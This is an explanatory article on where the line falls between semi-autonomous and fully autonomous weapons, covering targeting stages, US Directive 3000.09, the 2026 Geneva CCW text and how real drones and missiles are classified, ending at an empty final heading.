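# Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons: where the line falls, and whether a human decision justifies dual-use research

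## What does a weapon have to decide, and where can a person take part?

An autonomous weapon system, usually called "fully autonomous" in public debate, is one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Selecting means choosing a particular person or object as the target, and engaging means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon system may also do a lot by itself, but it is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

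Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they disagree about what to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and strictly limiting the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the US government did not support a ban and had argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk.

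A weapon "decides" what to attack by comparing sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, with a stored description of the kind of thing to attack, which the ICRC calls a target profile. A close enough match triggers the strike. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. A person always decides to launch the weapon, but weapons differ in how much people still have to decide after that.

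### One strike, stage by stage

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an air force wants to destroy a radar that guides enemy anti-aircraft missiles. The radar sits on a truck, and its crew switch it on for a few minutes at a time, then drive off and hide. An armed drone is circling within reach, and its crew are at a distant ground station.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides such an unplanned strike into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" mostly means identify. "Target" covers two acts worth separating, selecting the target and getting approval to hit it, which makes seven stages in all.

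Finding is noticing that something might be a target. For example, a receiver on the drone picks up a burst of radar signal, or software marks a truck-sized shape in the video. An analyst may also spot the truck on a screen. Commanders have already helped by choosing which area to watch and what to look for.

The next step is to identify the truck and establish exactly where it is. US airmen identify an object at up to three levels: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and then, where possible, what its crew intend. Software can do much of the work of identifying the type by comparing shape, heat and signal with a library of known vehicles. Intent is harder to identify because the clues depend on the situation, and the ICRC doubts that anyone can write them into a target profile. A person looking at the same video can also notice things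 that no library covers, such as villagers climbing over a truck that its crew abandoned a week ago.

Tracking means keeping a sensor on the truck as it moves. Machines do this well, and people mostly step in when the track breaks, for instance when the truck enters a tunnel. The crew may then have to find the truck again, and must identify any truck that comes out the other end. Neither automatic tracking nor automatic navigation by itself makes a weapon autonomous.

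At the selection stage, this truck becomes the target rather than the three others on the road. Staff check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to anything nearby, and match the truck with an available weapon. Software can rank the possible targets, propose a munition and calculate the likely blast area. People can accept or reject the ranking, or decide not to attack the truck because something else matters more.

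Approval is the step at which someone with the authority permits the attack. It may come from the drone's crew, an officer in an operations centre or, for certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander. This step requires no action by a machine. Designers and commanders choose whether to include it, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about that choice.

To engage, the crew confirm again that the target is hostile and release the missile, which may steer itself the rest of the way. In the last stage, assessment, sensors record the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, and people judge whether the radar is out of action and whether to strike again.

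All this can happen within about an hour. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city at about 2 p.m., controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. Roughly four-fifths of the hour had passed before the bomber turned towards the target. The U.S. Air Force likewise warns that selecting and approving a target can be the longest step, because it has so many requirements. Staff work three to four days ahead on targets they know in advance, but they may have only minutes for a target that will soon be gone, so they run the stages side by side to save time. An armed drone shortens the process further, since the aircraft that finds a target can also hit it, sometimes without lengthy coordination and approval.

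### In, on and out of the loop

The same strike can happen in three ways, usually named for the person's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing and firing.

With a human in the loop, the drone's software may find the truck, identify it, follow it and mark it on the screen, but nothing fires until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the software also selects and attacks the truck, while an operator watches and can call the attack off. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of doubt, distraction or a failed radio link, the drone attacks the truck in the second arrangement but not in the first.

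With a human out of the loop, the crew might instead launch a loitering munition, a small flying warhead that circles over an area until its sensors match something to the target profile. The crew choose the area, the hours of operation and the profile, then have no further part. The ICRC stresses that the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. If the radar crew have parked beside a school since the launch, nobody is in a position to notice. Still, "out of the loop" is a slight exaggeration, because people chose all the settings.

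The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to American policy. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to autonomous weapons under human supervision, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. A "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after launch, counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, as long as a person selected the target beforehand. The classification depends on who selected the target, and a person can do that well before the missile arrives.

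### An old example: the Phalanx gun

Weapons could engage targets automatically decades before the recent advances in AI. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends warships against missiles that have got past every other defence. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a kilometre in three seconds, so a person has little time to decide. The gun therefore searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result automatically. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an old fact sheet, records operational tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977. Production began the following year, and the first installation was on USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021).

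The crew are on the loop. They switch the gun to automatic, and the ICRC says that operators of this class of gun can cancel or suspend an attack. It also says such weapons have caused less alarm than newer ones because militaries have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under human supervision. Mines set a bad precedent. States were restricting automatic contact mines at sea as early as 1907, and most states eventually banned landmines triggered by a person's step or presence.

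As Phalanx's designers expanded its range of targets, they also gave people more opportunity to check them. The Block 1B version, which the Navy first installed in 1999, can also fire at helicopters and small fast boats. It added a camera sensor and, according to the manufacturer RTX's *Last line of defense*, control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. Little else looks like an incoming anti-ship missile, but a small fast boat may belong to a smuggler or a fisherman.

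### Weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people, but does not itself apply force. In the radar strike, it might sift a week of intercepted signals and list five places where the truck is probably hiding. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by the stage of targeting at which they act. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets while a mission is being carried out. Decision-support software can be used much earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and again after the strike, when they assess the damage.

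Errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If the software mistakes a water tanker for the radar truck, an autonomous weapon will attack the tanker unless something stops it. A decision-support system only displays the tanker as a target, and harm follows if a person believes the display and acts on it. The person's judgment is a safeguard, but only to the extent that they are willing to doubt the software.

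Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons overlap in practice. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator must engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it without the operator. A setting changes the operator's role, while the hardware stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification may have to depend on how a force uses a system as well as how engineers built it. The two kinds of weapon can also share components. The ICRC points out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that the same type of target-recognition software could control a weapon or merely advise the people who do.

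### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules matter most here, and the main treaty text for them is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which adds to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a war to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. For example, a drone crew may attack a radar truck but not the delivery van behind it.

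Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the truck is beside a crowded school, the crew may have to hold fire even though the radar is a lawful target. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that state practice has made this a rule of customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule is hard to apply because people must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which, as the humanitarian organisation Diakonia remarks in *The principle of proportionality*, have little to do with each other, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them.

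Precautions in attack are the steps people must take before an attack and, where they can, during it. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what was believed. If the school will empty in ten minutes and the truck will still be there, the crew should wait.

As the ICRC pointed out in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, these legal duties fall on the humans who use a system, and the system itself cannot comply with the law. Since nobody will review an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, the commander has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

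Some targets are harder for a weapon to identify correctly than others. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the sound and shape of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off. A weapon triggered by the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have borrowed could easily strike the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it to fire. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that soldiers misread such movements too. The ICRC objects that the machine can use only its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers it.

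### Dual-use research

Much of the technology in the radar strike began outside the military or also has uses there, which is how researchers become involved. "Dual use" has two meanings. In export controls, it describes research or technology with both civilian and military uses. *Double edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, takes its version of this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. A broader meaning, common in research ethics, covers any work that can be put to acceptable or harmful ends, whoever uses it. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) apply both meanings to information technology.

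Harmful uses and military uses of a technology overlap less than one might expect. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) cites the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which public-health authorities wanted for good reasons but which raised fears of lasting surveillance unrelated to any military use. An air force that uses image software to recognise a hospital and cancel a strike is using it for a military purpose, but few would call that use harmful.

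Object recognition in images has both civilian and military uses, and the military uses may or may not include a human decision. Suppose a university group trains a program to locate vehicles in aerial photographs. A city can use it to count traffic, and a relief agency can use it to see which roads are passable after a flood. An air force can use it to find and identify a radar truck, then send the result to an analyst, to an officer who must approve the strike, or straight to the weapon. The program may be nearly the same in each case, so the researchers cannot tell from their code whether a person will make a decision between the identification and the strike.

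Some researchers and companies know that a military will use their work, and are reassured by the promise that a human will approve each attack. Whether they should be reassured depends on three questions. The first is where the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons falls, when a switch on a Patriot console can move the system across it. The second is whether the person who approves a semi-autonomous strike really controls it, when software may already have found, identified and selected the target. The third is whether that control, if the person does have it, is enough to justify knowingly helping to build the system.

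## Where do official definitions put the line?

The best-known definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect in January 2023 and replaced *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which had the same number and much the same definitions. The directive binds the department's own staff and not other governments, but its terms are widely used outside the department.

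### The wording of the American directive

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" limits the test to what happens after someone has chosen the area, loaded the target profile and switched the weapon on. In 2023 the department shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

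An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system counts as an autonomous weapon even though a person is watching it. Its design must let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. That wording allows some damage before anyone reacts.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department permits the weapon to do nearly everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators, prioritizing the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. If software did all of this in the strike on the radar truck, the weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as a person had selected that truck.

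The distinction therefore depends on the word "select", and the department has changed its definition. In 2012, target selection was the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which is a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target "for engagement". The weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets itself, so the newer wording makes it less clear who has selected a truck when software highlights it as the one to hit and an operator clicks on it. The department presumably still means the operator. Neither definition specifies what the operator must know about the truck or how long they must look at it.

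The word "intended" causes another problem. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with good recognition software seems to meet both definitions if its owners always have a person choose the target. The department partly addresses this by treating any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. It also forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that require senior approval until they have it. Still, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that could operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

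There is a reasonable case for defining weapons by their intended use. Engineers could adapt many guided weapons to find and attack targets on their own, and a definition that covered all of them would be useless for deciding which ones deserve special scrutiny. But the intended use can change quickly, without any change to the hardware.

The phrase "specific target group" appeared in 2012 without a definition. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A weapon is therefore still semi-autonomous if an operator selects the eight tanks on a certain ridge and the weapon works out the order and timing of the attacks. If the operator orders it to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, it is autonomous because it selects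 the targets itself.

Targets can move after an operator selects them, however. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's selection lapsed when the formation broke up. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones then hit something unlawfully.

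### The passage on homing missiles

The second part of the definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers "fire and forget" munitions and missiles that lock on after launch. A lock-on-after-launch missile is fired before its seeker (the sensor in its nose) has the target in view. It flies to the target area, turns the seeker on and homes in on what it finds there, and nobody confirms that it has found the right target.

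The department counts these missiles as semi-autonomous only if their users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. For example, a crew might fire at a warship that is alone in open water, and time the shot so that the ship cannot have gone far when the missile arrives. If the crew instead fired into a busy shipping lane with no particular ship in mind, it would be hard to argue that they had selected the target.

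This is a sensible way to treat a type of weapon that armed forces have used for decades, but the test is loose because the department calls for maximising the probability without setting a minimum. In a crowded strait, the highest achievable probability may still be low.

### What the label changes

Many of the department's rules apply to both kinds of weapon. The design must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define. Both kinds also need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. An autonomous weapon must usually also pass a senior review twice.

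The first review comes before formal development and requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for more input. A testing plan and a preliminary legal review must be ready by then.

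The second review comes before the weapon enters service, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. By then, the developers must have test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to fool the weapon, and must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially.

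Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, again by selecting only equipment;
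- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it.

In 2023 the department added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. In 2012 it had exempted supervised guns only where they protected places or vehicles with people in them. The original exemption made sense because a ship's crew may have seconds to live and cannot approve every shot. That reasoning is less compelling for an empty boat, and navies are buying more and more of them.

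The label affects whether a weapon needs senior approval, and the organisation developing the weapon is the first to apply it. A service in a hurry has a reason to prefer the label that avoids this step. The armed services must submit any weapon that needs senior approval, and the department's purchasing rules must require a written record whenever someone decides that a weapon is exempt. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs approval when a service or agency asks.

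The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that chooses which trucks to attack, without human supervision, could lawfully enter American service if the right officials approved it twice. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. By definition, a person must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the department does not require its weapons to be semi-autonomous.

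One sentence in the 2012 version came closer to such a rule. It required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft would not start choosing their own targets if their radio link weakened or failed, as it can when an enemy jams it. The 2023 version omits this sentence. The omission may matter little in practice, since a drone designed to keep choosing targets without its link has an autonomous mode and needs senior review anyway. But the older text made the designer's duty explicit, and a force whose link is jammed would be tempted to let the drone carry on.

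### Attempts to revise the American rules in 2026

The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House issued a National Security Presidential Memorandum. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies it as NSPM-11. According to Just Security, the memorandum directed the executive branch to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfighting, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on 3 September. A revision could move the line, change the exemptions, or both.

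CSIS argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, as a drone or missile does. The directive currently applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets to a commander falls outside it, however much the commander relies on those recommendations. Just Security identifies a similar gap. The company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out a series of actions alongside human staff, and it is unclear how this would fit into the directive's three categories.

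The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a later administration could not abolish it by reissuing a directive. It would also add duties that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

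Taken literally, a duty to allow supervision and intervention would go further than the current directive. A munition that hunts out of radio contact probably could not satisfy it. But the committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also unclear who would do the checking, since the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

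Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon, think legislators are trying to draw the wrong kind of line. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they complain that the Senate draft contains dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation". They argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends partly on how people choose to use the weapon, although everyone wants it to be a yes-or-no property of the hardware. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

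This is surely right as a description of weapons, but it is less helpful as a rule, because someone has to decide whether each weapon goes to the three officials for review. Even a scale with ten degrees of autonomy would need a point above which review begins.

### A very broad definition and a very narrow one

The Red Cross drew its line elsewhere, for a different purpose. Like the American definition, its definition centers on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves after activation. But it makes no exception for old technology, defensive guns or mines, whereas the American directive excludes mines.

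The Red Cross proposes to ban only some of the weapons it defines as autonomous and to limit the rest, so an air-defence gun can fall within the definition and remain lawful. This weakens the objection, which critics sometimes raise, that a definition broad enough to include landmines is of little use in an argument about AI.

Britain used to define autonomy much more narrowly than the Pentagon. In a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand higher-level intent and work out how to achieve it. It called a machine that followed its programming, however elaborate, "automated". No weapon at the time came close to meeting the ministry's definition of autonomous. The ministry could therefore promise never to develop fully autonomous weapons and still build a weapon that the Pentagon would have called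 autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended bringing the definition into line with those of other countries.

These definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Pentagon needs to know which projects must go to senior officials, and the Red Cross wants to know which weapons need legal scrutiny. Problems arise when a government uses a definition made for one purpose to serve another. The British definition might have been useful in a discussion of machine intelligence, but a promise about weapons based on it ruled out almost nothing.

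### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so its expert group needed a description that every country could accept, including the United States, Russia and Austria. The group, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in The Express Tribune, 2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The report contains possible elements of a future agreement and is not itself a treaty.

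Its paragraph 25 "characterizes" lethal autonomous weapon systems, a word that commits governments to less than "defines" would. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the paragraph and examines its wording. Such a system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, and of doing so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

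The most important word is "capable". On the day of adoption, the chair put on record that the group understood the test to be what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. His statement is in a United Nations transcript made by automatic speech recognition. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. The American directive differs because its definition relies heavily on the word "intended". A drone that could find and attack targets by itself, but whose owners always choose them, has a good claim to be semi-autonomous under the directive but is probably autonomous under the Geneva text.

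Capability also settles what "lethal" means. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, did not mention death in its main sentence. A separate point kept a system within the characterisation even if someone could use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The final text puts "loss of life" in the main sentence, but weapons aimed at equipment can still be covered, because the chair recorded that "capable" also applies to the manner of engagement. For example, a weapon that could kill a driver is covered even if it is only ever used to destroy parked trucks.

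### The dispute over "identify"

In the American and Red Cross definitions, a weapon selects a target, then engages it or applies force to it. The Geneva text adds "identify". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, the chair's September 2025 draft also had only "select and engage", and whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues at that week's meeting. The chair then restored the word and added a sub-paragraph for delegations that feared the word would narrow the scope, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

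Adding "identify" to "select and engage" can narrow a definition, because a system then has to do all three to be covered. Suppose staff load a munition with the heat pattern and outline of a certain type of radar truck, then send it to find one. A government that wanted to keep this munition outside the rules could argue that its staff did the identifying when they described the truck, and that the munition only selected and engaged. That argument isn't available if the definition requires only selecting and engaging.

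The December draft addressed this directly in a new sub-paragraph, under which a system was not excluded from the characterisation just because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". With that provision in place, the third verb did little harm, and some delegations liked it. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Nigeria's delegation called the three-verb version clear, functional and technologically neutral.

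The final text keeps the protection, with a qualification. As the chair explained it, the sub-paragraph now has two sentences. The first deals with a set of potential targets, or their characteristics. A system stays inside the characterisation if people give it a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The second deals with a "specific group of targets", meaning one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. The chair's example was a particular formation. By implication, a weapon that can only attack such a group falls outside the characterisation.

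This is nearly the American line. Both texts count selecting the eight tanks on the ridge as a human choice of target, but not ordering an attack on any tank of that model. The agreement comes after more than ten years of argument and includes countries that agree on little else. Like the American definition, it leaves unresolved what happens when the eight tanks drive off in different directions.

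### How much of a network is the weapon?

The other notable change since December is that the final version describes a system's combination of weapons and components as "operating together", where the draft had "functionally integrated". The chair told delegations that the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms they might understand differently.

Sari is not convinced, and argues that under the older wording a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm what it is, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can be different for the next target, so it may be impossible to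 say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon.

Combined with the test of capability, this could make the characterisation very broad. Sari suggests that equipment that is not a weapon might count as a component because it *may* contribute to an autonomous strike. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to give it the legal review that the protocol requires for new weapons. It is unclear whether the group intended this. This reading would bring the text close to what CSIS recommends for the American directive, and it might cover target-recognition software that began in a university laboratory.

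Turkey evidently saw a risk of this kind. Before the adoption, its delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. The delegate added that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Such statements show how differently governments may read the text, though they do not change it. Austria's delegate, by contrast, told a preparatory meeting a few days later that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. These remarks are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

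### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations, and the CCW's member states had to decide what to do with its text. They met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference, where the main question was whether to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

The legal news service Jurist reports that the conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. Governments put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The CCW has 128 members and acts by consensus, so a few objections were enough to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations.

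Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but according to Jurist that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the chair's draft, and by August 2026 that number had risen to over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

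These governments argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria's delegate gave two further reasons at the preparatory meeting. The first was that without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation, and the law would weaken as the interpretations diverged. The second was that ten years of discussion had already covered the issues, so another mandate only to discuss them would settle nothing.

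The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding agreement, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's delegate had given his government's reasons in September, saying that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also claimed that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

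Russia's point about existing law is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. An attack that fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers is illegal whatever carries it out, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But this does not resolve Austria's concern. If each state decides for itself what human control requires, two armies can use the same weapons in the same way and classify them differently, one as supervised and the other as autonomous.

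The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Another diplomat, from a country that wants new laws, told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one in another forum, as a group of governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, because no single country could block it, but the large arms producers would probably stay out.

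## Which side of the line do real weapons fall on?

Classifying a real weapon as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous requires knowing who chose the target, how long before the strike, and what the weapon could still do by itself after that choice. Makers rarely publish all of this, and armed forces publish less. Some weapons are still easy to classify. For others, the answer depends on a setting, an order or a disputed account of what happened in battle.

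### Weapons aimed at one particular thing

The easiest cases to classify are drones that a person steers towards a target and that fly only the last stretch on their own. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew the drone themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed. These versions were semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target shortly before impact.

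Some Ukrainian drones do much the same, because Russian jamming often cuts the link to the operator near the front. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on research by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, describes drones that fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres themselves. They were rare in 2024. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for that year, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance.

Russia has since made a simple version of this feature standard on the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026) cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025. The operator locks the drone onto a target, and the drone continues toward it if the signal is lost. The Department of Defense's 2012 rule on lost links would have allowed this, because it only barred weapons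 from selecting new targets after losing contact.

The Molniya tracks an object that moves and stands out from its background, without recognising what the object is. If the lock slipped from an armoured car to a van beside it, the drone would presumably hit the van. That would be a terrible error, but it would not make the weapon autonomous, because the drone, like a stray bomb, would not have chosen what it hit.

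Ukraine's Spiderweb raid is harder to classify. On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, used 117 small drones to attack aircraft at four Russian airfields. In UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*, the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, says that each operator had a specific aircraft to hit. Janes quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a "specifically designated target".

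Outside accounts differ on how much the drones could do. Just Security says they had enough onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks machine vision may have guided them in the final phase but says there is no direct evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that the Ukrainians had trained software on Russian aircraft types in Ukrainian museums.

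The drone was semi-autonomous if such software only helped it steer to its assigned bomber, but autonomous if it could find a parking stand empty and switch to another bomber of the same type that nobody had selected. The SBU's account describes assigned aircraft, so "semi-autonomous" is the better guess. Parked bombers also stay where they are, so an operator's choice would usually still pick out the same aircraft hours later.

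### Weapons that search

A homing missile that locks on after launch has to find its target by itself. Gubrud (2015), an arms-control researcher, used the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as his main example in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, relying partly on a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin. In the video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies its target among several ships and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon nevertheless confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

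That label can be correct. If an officer chose a particular cruiser and the missile must find it again, a person selected the target, even if that was half an hour ago. If the officer wanted any cruiser of that class sunk, nobody selected a particular one, and under the department's 2023 wording the missile would be autonomous. The missile might behave identically in both cases, attacking whatever matches its stored description well enough. As Gubrud points out, its designers can set a high threshold for a match but can't require certainty, because the missile would then never hit a target.

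The Israeli Harpy drone attacks without anyone choosing a particular target. Its users launch it into an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It can stay there for up to nine hours, and it dives onto any such radar it detects. This description comes from a 2021 article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. The maker's website called the Harpy "an autonomous weapon", and according to Just Security it arguably meets the American definition of one. It has been able to find and attack radars in this way since the early 1990s.

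The Harpy has caused less alarm than newer drones because it targets radars, and civilians rarely carry anything that resembles one. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but a system that recognises people by sight might mistake the child for a soldier. An autonomous weapon can therefore be less likely to kill the wrong person than a semi-autonomous one used carelessly.

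### When the tanks scatter

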